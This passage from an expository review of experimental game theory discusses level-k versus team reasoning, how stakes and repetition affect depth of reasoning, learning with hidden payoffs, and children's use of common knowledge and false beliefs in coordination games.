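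If choices depend this much on beliefs, a measured level depends on the partner as well as the player. For example, a high-label player who gives way to a low-label partner but insists against a high-label one would get two different levels under the same level-0 rule, even though their reasoning ability hadn't changed.

### Asking "what should we do?"

Some economists and philosophers doubt that people use levels in coordination games at all. According to Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach's theory of *team reasoning*, players ask "what should we do?" rather than "what will my partner do?". Each player finds the best combination of choices for the pair and does their part, without predicting the other's choice. In a stag hunt, a team reasoner joins immediately. An experimenter who fits a level-k model to such a person's choices will still find a level, but it won't describe how the person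 reasoned.

The two theories are hard to tell apart because they often predict the same choice. Suppose two people each choose €10, €9 or €8 and win that amount only if their choices match. A team reasoner picks €10 because it is best for both. A level-1 player, who thinks the partner picks at random, also picks €10, because each option is equally likely to match and €10 pays the most. *Focal Points Revisited* (Bardsley and Ule, 2017) tests a game in which the predictions differ. Two players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10. If the numbers match, each wins that amount, and if they don't, each loses the larger of the two. Matching on 10 is best for the pair, but choosing 10 against a partner who picks at random loses 8 on average. The best choices against that partner are 2 and 3, which each lose 5.2 on average.

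Of 44 participants in Amsterdam, 64 per cent chose 10 and 7 per cent chose 2 or 3 when playing with a human partner. When the same people played with a partner whose number the computer drew at random, only 11 per cent chose 2 or 3, and the most common choice was 1, which loses slightly more on average than 2 or 3. So people didn't behave as if their human partner would choose at random, and they weren't good at finding the best response when the partner did. Both results are a problem for any model in which level-1 players calculate a best response to random choices.

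Bardsley and Ule then made the best joint number harder to find, because doubts about the partner's ability should matter more in a difficult game. In one version, matching on a prime number paid its full value and matching on any other number paid half, so 7 was the best choice. Across three such games with 90 new participants, 46 to 50 per cent chose the best joint number, and 4 to 25 per cent made the best response to a random partner. Each person then played again, this time with a computer that always picked the best joint number. Thirty-five people changed their choice, and 26 of them had chosen a lower, less risky number with the human partner. Some people apparently allowed for mistakes by their partner, but everyone played with the human first, so a few may just have worked out the answer in the meantime.

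These experiments rule out only the version of the level-k model in which level-0 players choose at random. If level-0 players instead pick the biggest prize, players at level 1 and above choose 10 too. This version predicts the same choices as team reasoning in all of these games, so the choices alone can't distinguish the two.

Messages can help, and van Elten and Penczynski searched them for signs of both kinds of thinking. When X and Y paid everyone the same, 96 per cent of people proposed X, and two randomly chosen teams would have matched 93 per cent of the time. With the four-cent difference in payoffs, the match rate fell to 49 per cent. The assistants counted using the label to find a common choice as a form of team reasoning, and they found it in 47 of 105 messages in the equal game and 6 of 112 in the unequal one. The estimated average level was higher in the unequal game, at 1.28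 compared with 0.49, even though people coordinated less well there.

The average level of 0.49 isn't a sign of poor reasoning, because level 0 can include both players who ignored the other team and players who worked out how to coordinate with it. For example, the assistants placed a student who wrote "X because it is in first place" at level 0 and also counted the message as team reasoning. That student may have chosen without thinking about the other team, or may have seen that being first makes X the obvious choice for both teams.

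The messages are also weaker evidence for team reasoning than they seem from the counts. Van Elten and Penczynski found only two messages that might show a writer asking what "we", meaning both teams together, should do. Most of the others show people looking for a rule that both teams could follow, which a person can do while still thinking of the other team as separate and trying to predict it.

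None of these games has hidden information, and adding it makes team reasoning harder. A team reasoner in the Canteen Dilemma needs a rule that covers every arrival time. The best rule for the pair is always to go to the office, but hardly anyone adopted it. In the electronic mail game, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 20, the best rule for the pair is to go to the cinema after a single message. People in the experiment Camerer reported started close to this rule but moved away from it with practice, even though a pair that had found the best rule would have had no reason to give it up.

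## Stakes, repetition and participants

If depth of reasoning were a fixed trait, a person who took two steps of reasoning in one game would take two in every game, regardless of the reward or how much they had practiced. Most tests of this prediction use games in which everyone knows the payoffs, and only a few use coordination games with hidden information.

### When another step is worth the effort

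Alaoui and colleagues explained their battle of the sexes results with the idea, from Alaoui and Penta's (2014) *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, that people stop thinking when a further step isn't worth the effort. In that paper's model, the effort a step takes depends on the person and on how hard the game is to think about, while the step's value depends only on the payoffs. A person takes the next step as long as its value is at least as great as the effort.

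Suppose Ines's first four steps of reasoning take 2, 5, 12 and 30 units of effort. If each step is worth 10 units to her, she stops after two. If higher payoffs make each step worth 15, she takes a third. The model assumes only that people behave as if they did this calculation, whether or not they actually do it.

In this model, Ines's choice depends on how far she reasons and how far she thinks Tom reasons. If she has taken four steps but thinks Tom has taken only one, she best-responds to a player who took one step. If she thinks Tom reasons further than she does, she plays at her own limit because she can't follow his reasoning. Paying only Ines more can therefore change her choice if she thinks Tom is more sophisticated than she is. If she thinks he is less sophisticated, her choice changes only if his reward also rises and she expects him to think harder.

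To test the model, Alaoui and Penta used the 11–20 game, which gives a bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player, with the numbers in their usual order. They added a rule that gives each player 10 extra tokens if their requests are equal, which stops the chain of reasoning at 11. Without that rule, the best response to a request of 11 is 20, so the chain starts again from the top, and the experimenters couldn't tell whether a higher request came from shallower or deeper reasoning.

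One experiment divided 120 students at a university in Barcelona into two groups, by field of study in some sessions and by score on a reasoning test in others. Students played against members of both groups and saw no results until the end. A token was worth five euro cents. For both players, the bonus was 20 tokens in half of the main treatments and 80 in the other half.

| Student's group | Partner's group | Average request, bonus of 20 | Average request, bonus of 80 |
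|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and sciences, or high score | same | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Maths and sciences, or high score | other | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| Humanities, or low score | same | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Humanities, or low score | other | 16.8 | 15.6 |

If level 0 requests 20, each token below 20 counts as one step of reasoning. Quadrupling the bonus therefore added about half a step in the first group and a little over one step in the second. The change was statistically significant in every comparison, and about 80 per cent of individuals' changes were in the direction the model predicts.

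The students whom others regarded as less sophisticated requested lower amounts, so by this measure they reasoned further, but they didn't necessarily earn more. Against the choices people actually made, requests of 17 or 18 earned the most, and 11, where the full chain of reasoning ends, earned the least in nearly every treatment.

A higher bonus can also lower requests without any extra reasoning. Suppose that Ines thinks there is a 35 per cent chance that Tom requests 20, a 40 per cent chance that he requests 19 and a 25 per cent chance that he requests 18. These are her average earnings, including the tokens for equal requests:

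| Ines requests | Bonus of 20 | Bonus of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 30.0 | 51.0 |
| 18 | 28.5 | 52.5 |

The player switches from 19 to 18 because the bonus now outweighs the token she gives up, though her beliefs and reasoning haven't changed. Alaoui and Penta can't separate this effect from deeper thinking in their data because they recorded requests but not beliefs.

Stakes also affected how much the partner mattered. With the smaller bonus, students in the first group requested somewhat more against the other group than against their own, but this difference largely disappeared with the larger bonus. Alaoui and Penta suggest that these students expected everyone to think hard once enough money was at stake.

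Arad and Rubinstein, who invented the game, reported less sensitivity to payoffs. In *The 11-20 Money Request Game* (2012), almost all participants took at most three steps of reasoning, and they did not take more when the level-0 request was made more attractive.

### Higher payoffs in coordination games

The 11–20 game rewards players for being one step ahead, but in a coordination game an extra step may not help. Suppose Liz and Robert have lost each other in the department store, and that without thinking about it, Robert would go to the second floor and Liz to the third. If both take one step of reasoning, Robert goes to the third floor and Liz to the second. If both take two steps, each makes their original choice again. They meet only when one takes an odd number of steps and the other an even number. If both had first thought of the second floor, further reasoning would not have changed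 either choice.

Alaoui and Penta describe this pattern for coordination games in general. Paying people to think harder therefore won't reliably help them match, and may only change where in the cycle they stop.

Payoffs can still change behaviour a great deal. Alaoui and Penta reanalyse experiments by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, including one on a weak-link game similar to Devetag and colleagues'. Two players each chose an effort from 110 to 170 and earned the lower of the two efforts minus a cost for each unit of their own. When a unit cost 0.1, most choices were near 170, and when it cost 0.9, most were near 110. A level-1 player, who expects their partner to choose at random, would choose 164 and 116 in the two versions, and so would every higher level, so the experiment shows that people respond to risk but not how deeply they think.

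In another of Goeree and Holt's games, matching on a high option paid both players 180, matching on a low option paid both 90, and choosing different options paid nothing. The column player also had a safe option worth 40, which was never a sensible choice because tossing a coin between high and low earns at least 45 on average. The experimenters changed only what the row player earned by choosing low when the column player took the safe option. When this payoff rose from 0 to 400, the share of pairs matching on high fell from 80 to 32 per cent.

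This change doesn't affect the equilibria, but it does affect what a level-1 player chooses. A row player who expects the column player to pick each option a third of the time earns 60 on average from high. Low earns 30 on average in the first version and 163 in the second. The row player therefore switches to low, and a level-2 column player expects this and does the same. A payoff that players should almost never receive can spoil coordination because it changes the best response to a level-0 partner.

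In all of these games, both players knew all the payoffs. There is much less evidence on stakes from coordination games with hidden information. Deutchman suggests that low stakes may have weakened the effect of common knowledge in his online games, where people decided whether to contribute 30 cents to a group project. About 74 per cent contributed, which left little room for common knowledge to raise the figure. He also cites an earlier study in which larger stakes made no meaningful difference, so low stakes may not be the reason.

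The cost-benefit model offers one explanation for Cornand and Heinemann's results, since another step of reasoning in their game earned people almost nothing. But small rewards can't be the full explanation, because players in the Canteen Dilemma were overconfident even though they had far more at stake.

### Practice in games without hidden information

Repeating a game gives people time to think and shows them what others do, either of which can change their measured level. Lindner and Sutter (2013), in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11–20 money request game*, had people play the original version of the game, without the tokens for equal requests, five times. Depth of reasoning was very limited at first, and they conclude that there was "at best, little learning".

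This game may be poorly suited to studying learning, because players have no single request to settle on. In the number game, players who learn to guess lower than last time eventually reach 0 and can stay there. In the original 11–20 game, once people request low amounts, the best response is to go back to 20. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which players request 15 and 16 a quarter of the time each, 17 a fifth of the time, and 18, 19 and 20 with probabilities of 15, 10 and 5 per cent. A group is unlikely to find these proportions in five attempts.

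When Lindner and Sutter made people decide quickly, their choices came closer to this equilibrium. It would be strange if people reasoned better in a hurry, and Lindner and Sutter say the match may be a coincidence. They suggest that quick decisions rely on intuition, which makes the higher, safer numbers less tempting. Careless choices would produce a similar pattern, because a person who clicks at random requests 17 or less 70 per cent of the time, as often as an equilibrium player.

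*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* reports a clearer change with experience. In the experiment, 394 students at Purdue University played 25 repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner. In every round, each player chose to cooperate or defect. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator 12. Each earned 25 if both defected, and 32, 40 or 48, depending on the session, if both cooperated. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average.

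Students didn't choose round by round. Before each game they picked one of ten complete strategies, such as always defecting, or "grim", which cooperates until the partner defects and then defects for good. If mutual cooperation pays 40, two players who choose between these two strategies are in a stag hunt. These are their average earnings over a whole game:

| Own strategy | Partner plays grim | Partner always defects |
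|---|---|---|
| Grim | 160 | 87 |
| Always defect | 125 | 100 |

Students knew all the payoffs but not their partner's strategy. Before the first and last games, they said how likely they thought others were to pick each strategy. The experimenters counted students as level 1 if their beliefs were close to an even spread over the ten strategies and their chosen strategy was close to the best response. Level-2 students had to expect others to play like level 1 and respond to that. The experimenters set the allowed error to maximize the number of students who fitted exactly one of the two levels.

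| Students who fitted | First game | Twenty-fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only | 14.7% | 7.6% |
| Level 2 only | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Both levels | 34.5% | 25.6% |
| Neither | 30.7% | 34.1% |

The share of students at level 2 grew by more than half. But even in the last game, about 60 per cent of students fitted both levels or neither, so the change in the average student's reasoning is less certain than it appears from the first two rows. The experimenters also left out levels above 2, because working out a third step over ten strategies seemed implausibly hard.

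The students may have learned what to expect from others rather than reasoned further. After 24 games, they had watched many partners cooperate, punish and defect, and fewer of them still expected an even spread of strategies. The number of students in groups with nearly even expectations fell from 187 in the first game to 113 in the last. The experiment would place a student at level 2 if they had learned from watching that others tend to play like level 1, even if they never worked out why a level-1 player would do so.

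In several other experiments, researchers estimated players' levels of reasoning round by round and found that they rose with experience. Practice has not had a consistent effect in the coordination games with hidden information. Canteen Dilemma players hardly changed their choices, while email game players in the experiment Camerer reported became more cautious.

### Learning without knowing the partner's payoffs

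A player may know their own payoffs but not their partner's. This hidden information concerns what the partner wants, unlike the price of hot dogs or the time of a bus. In *Knowing me, knowing you*, Alshaikhmubarak, Hales and colleagues (2025) compared people who saw only their own payoffs with people who saw both players'. Some played a stag hunt and others a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, repeatedly, with the computer drawing their partner at random each time. After every round they learned what the partner had done.

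According to the paper's supplementary information, the computer split each session's participants into two groups for 40 rounds, and everyone played only against the other group. People knew that everyone in the other group had the same payoffs, but those in the partial-information version saw a table with their partner's numbers covered up. One randomly chosen round counted for payment.

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, seeing both sets of payoffs helped people reach the best joint outcome in the early rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma this advantage didn't last, and people moved towards defecting whether or not they saw their partner's payoffs. In the stag hunt, seeing the partner's payoffs made a substantial difference in all rounds and affected which equilibrium people moved towards.

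Hiding the partner's column affected choices in the first round, so some people must have been using the partner's payoffs. A level-1 player who expects the partner to choose at random doesn't need those payoffs and would choose the same option without seeing them. The people who used them may have been working out what the partner would do, which takes a second step of reasoning. They may instead have been looking for the outcome that was best for both, as a team reasoner does, which also requires seeing both columns.

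The later difference fits the structure of the stag hunt. If many people join in the first rounds, their partners learn that joining is worthwhile and the group can settle there, whereas if few join, others learn to play safe. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so early cooperation has no equilibrium to settle into. Alshaikhmubarak and colleagues fitted a learning model in which people form expectations from what past partners did, starting with an initial expectation weighted as one round of play. They found that payoff information affected both how people started and how they learned.

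In a study published in 2014, Nick Feltovich and Sobei Oda ran six games, including the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, in which players didn't know their partner's payoffs. According to the same supplement, pairs who stayed together often coordinated more, earned more and settled into stable play sooner than people who changed partners. The experiment didn't include a version with known payoffs, so it can't show whether a fixed partner makes up for the missing information.

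A fixed partner can learn from a player's past choices, so someone who joins and loses 5 today may persuade the same partner to join tomorrow. If partners change, the one who learned from that choice will probably be playing with somebody else. A fixed partner isn't enough to ensure coordination, though. Players in the Canteen Dilemma kept the same colleague throughout, and almost none settled on the office.

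Forty rounds may be too few to show how people play once they have finished learning. Friedman and colleagues had people play 1,200 rounds of a market game without seeing the payoff rules. In this game, companies do best if they all limit production, but each is tempted to produce more. Pairs competed hard for the first few dozen rounds, then came to cooperate almost fully. Huck and colleagues used a similar game and showed some people what they could have earned in the previous round. This information helped them cooperate during the first 30 rounds, but from about round 150 those who had it cooperated less. These games resemble the prisoner's dilemma more than the stag hunt, but they suggest that an effect seen at round 40 may not last until round 400.

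Computer simulations suggest that quick learning can be a disadvantage. In *Inefficient Learning Leads to Efficient Coordination* (2026), simulated players in a stag hunt learned only from the results of their choices, without knowing the payoffs. They reached the best joint outcome when they learned slowly and sometimes made mistakes. A slow learner doesn't give up on cooperating after one failure, and an occasional mistake can lead a pair to try it again. People may not learn this way, but the simulation shows that a pair can learn to coordinate without reasoning about each other's minds.

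### Differences between people

People's levels vary across games more than a fixed trait would. Wang and colleagues found that students' levels in two different games were unrelated. Georganas and colleagues found that people's levels could persist within a class of similar games but didn't necessarily carry over to another class. Danz and colleagues estimated people's levels in the same repeated game twice, once from their choices and once from their stated beliefs, and found that the two estimates usually agreed. A person's level therefore seems to describe fairly well how they approach a particular game. None of this evidence comes from a coordination game with hidden information.

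Ability explains some of the differences between people. The students in the repeated prisoner's dilemmas took a test of 11 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing piece, and higher scorers were more likely to be at level 2 than at level 1. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* lists six earlier studies that measured levels one round at a time and also linked higher levels to ability. Georganas and colleagues' study is the exception and found mostly no link.

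Students with higher scores did not cooperate more, however. Other researchers have found that more able players cooperate more in repeated prisoner's dilemmas because they make fewer mistakes in carrying out their strategies. In this experiment the computer carried out the strategies, so nobody could make that kind of mistake. Ability may help people coordinate by making them more reliable at carrying out their strategies, as well as by letting them reason further.

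Most of these experiments use university students, and some use online workers. Differences between two groups of adults can come from ability, experience or trust in the instructions. Children offer a different comparison, because psychologists know roughly when they begin to understand other people's beliefs. From about age four, children can usually predict that someone will look for an object where that person wrongly believes it to be. At around six, they start to understand that someone can be wrong about what another person believes.

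### Children and public announcements

In *Children Use Common Knowledge to Solve Coordination Problems*, Deutchman and McAuliffe (2023) adapted the messenger and loudspeaker of the butcher and baker game for children. They tested 133 American children aged six to nine over video calls. In each of three animated stories, the child imagined deciding whether to go to the park to play with a friend or stay at home. Playing together was the most fun, staying at home was a little fun, and going to the park alone was no fun. The park was sometimes closed, and a messenger had just brought news that it was open. Like the bakers, the child had private, secondary or common knowledge of this news. In the private version, the messenger didn't say whether the friend knew.

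The children's task was a coordination game with hidden information, though nobody earned anything and the friend was imaginary. Every child heard one story of each kind, whereas each adult in the butcher and baker game saw only one condition. The children's responses are therefore better evidence that the same person answers differently when the news becomes public.

Children went to the park most often when the announcement gave them common knowledge, less often with secondary knowledge and least often with private knowledge. Deutchman reports the differences as odds (the chance of going divided by the chance of staying at home). The odds were 0.32 times as high with secondary knowledge as with common knowledge, and 0.07 times as high with private knowledge. A child with a 90 per cent chance of going after the announcement would have about a 74 per cent chance with secondary knowledge and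 a little under 40 per cent with private knowledge.

All differences between the three conditions were statistically significant, and the children's predictions about the friend showed the same order. The children were also surer of those predictions when the news was public. The gap between private and secondary knowledge is the most relevant to how children reason. They do seem to take the friend's knowledge into account, because hearing that the friend also knew about the park should have made little difference if they responded only to the publicity of a loudspeaker.

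The experimenters made this easier than it would be in everyday life. Before choosing, each child answered three questions about who knew what, and heard the relevant part of the story again after a wrong answer. Deutchman and McAuliffe excluded the few who still failed. Each child heard all three versions of the story, so some may also have noticed the differences and guessed that they were supposed to matter.

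Deutchman expected the effect of common knowledge to grow between the ages of six and nine but found no sign of this. The study was too small to rule it out, because its estimate of how the gap between common and private knowledge changes with age is consistent with a fairly large change in one direction or a small one in the other.

### What six-year-olds do with a partner's mistake

In *I Know You Don't Know I Know*, Grueneisen, Wyman and Tomasello (2015) tested whether children can use a partner's false belief to coordinate for a real reward. They recruited 104 six-year-olds in Leipzig, who played in pairs. Each pair faced four boxes of gummy bears, and each child had one ball. A box opened only if both children put their balls into it. They chose one after the other, without talking or seeing each other's choice. Pictures showed that one box held four gummy bears and the others held two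 each.

While Lena was outside, the experimenter told Mia that he had mixed up the pictures and that the four gummy bears were really in another box. To match Lena's choice, Mia had to realise that Lena would trust the picture, and then choose the wrongly marked box too. About 56 per cent of children in Mia's place did so. In a control group, where children got two balls and could open a box alone, only 8 per cent chose the wrongly marked box.

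Lena's task was harder. She had watched the scene on a monitor without Mia knowing, so she knew where the four gummy bears were and that Mia knew too. To match Mia, Lena had to work out that Mia thought Lena still believed the picture. Forty-six per cent of children in Lena's place chose the marked box, compared with 19 per cent of those who could open a box alone.

Many children could explain their choice. Of the 13 in Mia's place who chose the marked box and gave a reason, nine mentioned the partner, while most of those who chose another box talked about the sweets. In Lena's place, five of the 11 who chose the marked box and gave a reason mentioned what the partner believed. None of the children who could open a box alone mentioned a partner.

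One of the adults told Lena that Mia didn't know Lena had been watching and would probably choose the box she expected Lena to choose. Lena still had to work out which box that was, but she didn't have to realize on her own that Mia was thinking about her. This made her task easier than the Canteen Dilemma, where nobody tells players what their colleague might be worried about.

Choosing another box wasn't necessarily a failure of reasoning either. The marked box really held two gummy bears, and the correct box held four. If 56 per cent of the children in Mia's place choose the marked box, Lena would get about 1.1 gummy bears on average by choosing it too. She would do better with the box of four if over 28 per cent of them choose that one. A child who doubted that her partner would think about her at all could have done well by choosing the larger prize, just as a baker who doubts the butcher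 can do well by making dinner rolls.

Children seem to manage recursive reasoning earlier when trying to match a partner than when trying to beat an opponent. Grueneisen and colleagues mention a competitive computer game in which nine- and ten-year-olds could allow for an opponent's next move but not reliably for the opponent's prediction of their own move. The tasks also differ in many other ways, including how much the adults explain, so the age gap may not come from the children's goals alone.

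Even younger children take account of what a partner is likely to know. In *Children's capacity to use cultural focal points in coordination problems* (2016), 57 five-year-olds hid a sticker in the box where another child was most likely to look. Some boxes had marks that only members of the child's own culture would recognise. Children chose these boxes more often when the other child came from the same culture. When 57 others played a competitive version, they did the opposite. Neither version requires several layers of reasoning, because a child only has to consider what the other child knows.

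Other studies of children suggest that a public signal can replace much of the reasoning. In a stag hunt that Grueneisen and colleagues describe, children were more willing to risk the joint option when their partner made eye contact and looked pleased. Eye contact gives both children a reason to think they have understood each other, without either having to work through layers of what each thinks the other thinks. Most of these children lived in Germany or the United States, and Deutchman notes that the age at which children come to understand other people's beliefs differs substantially between societies.
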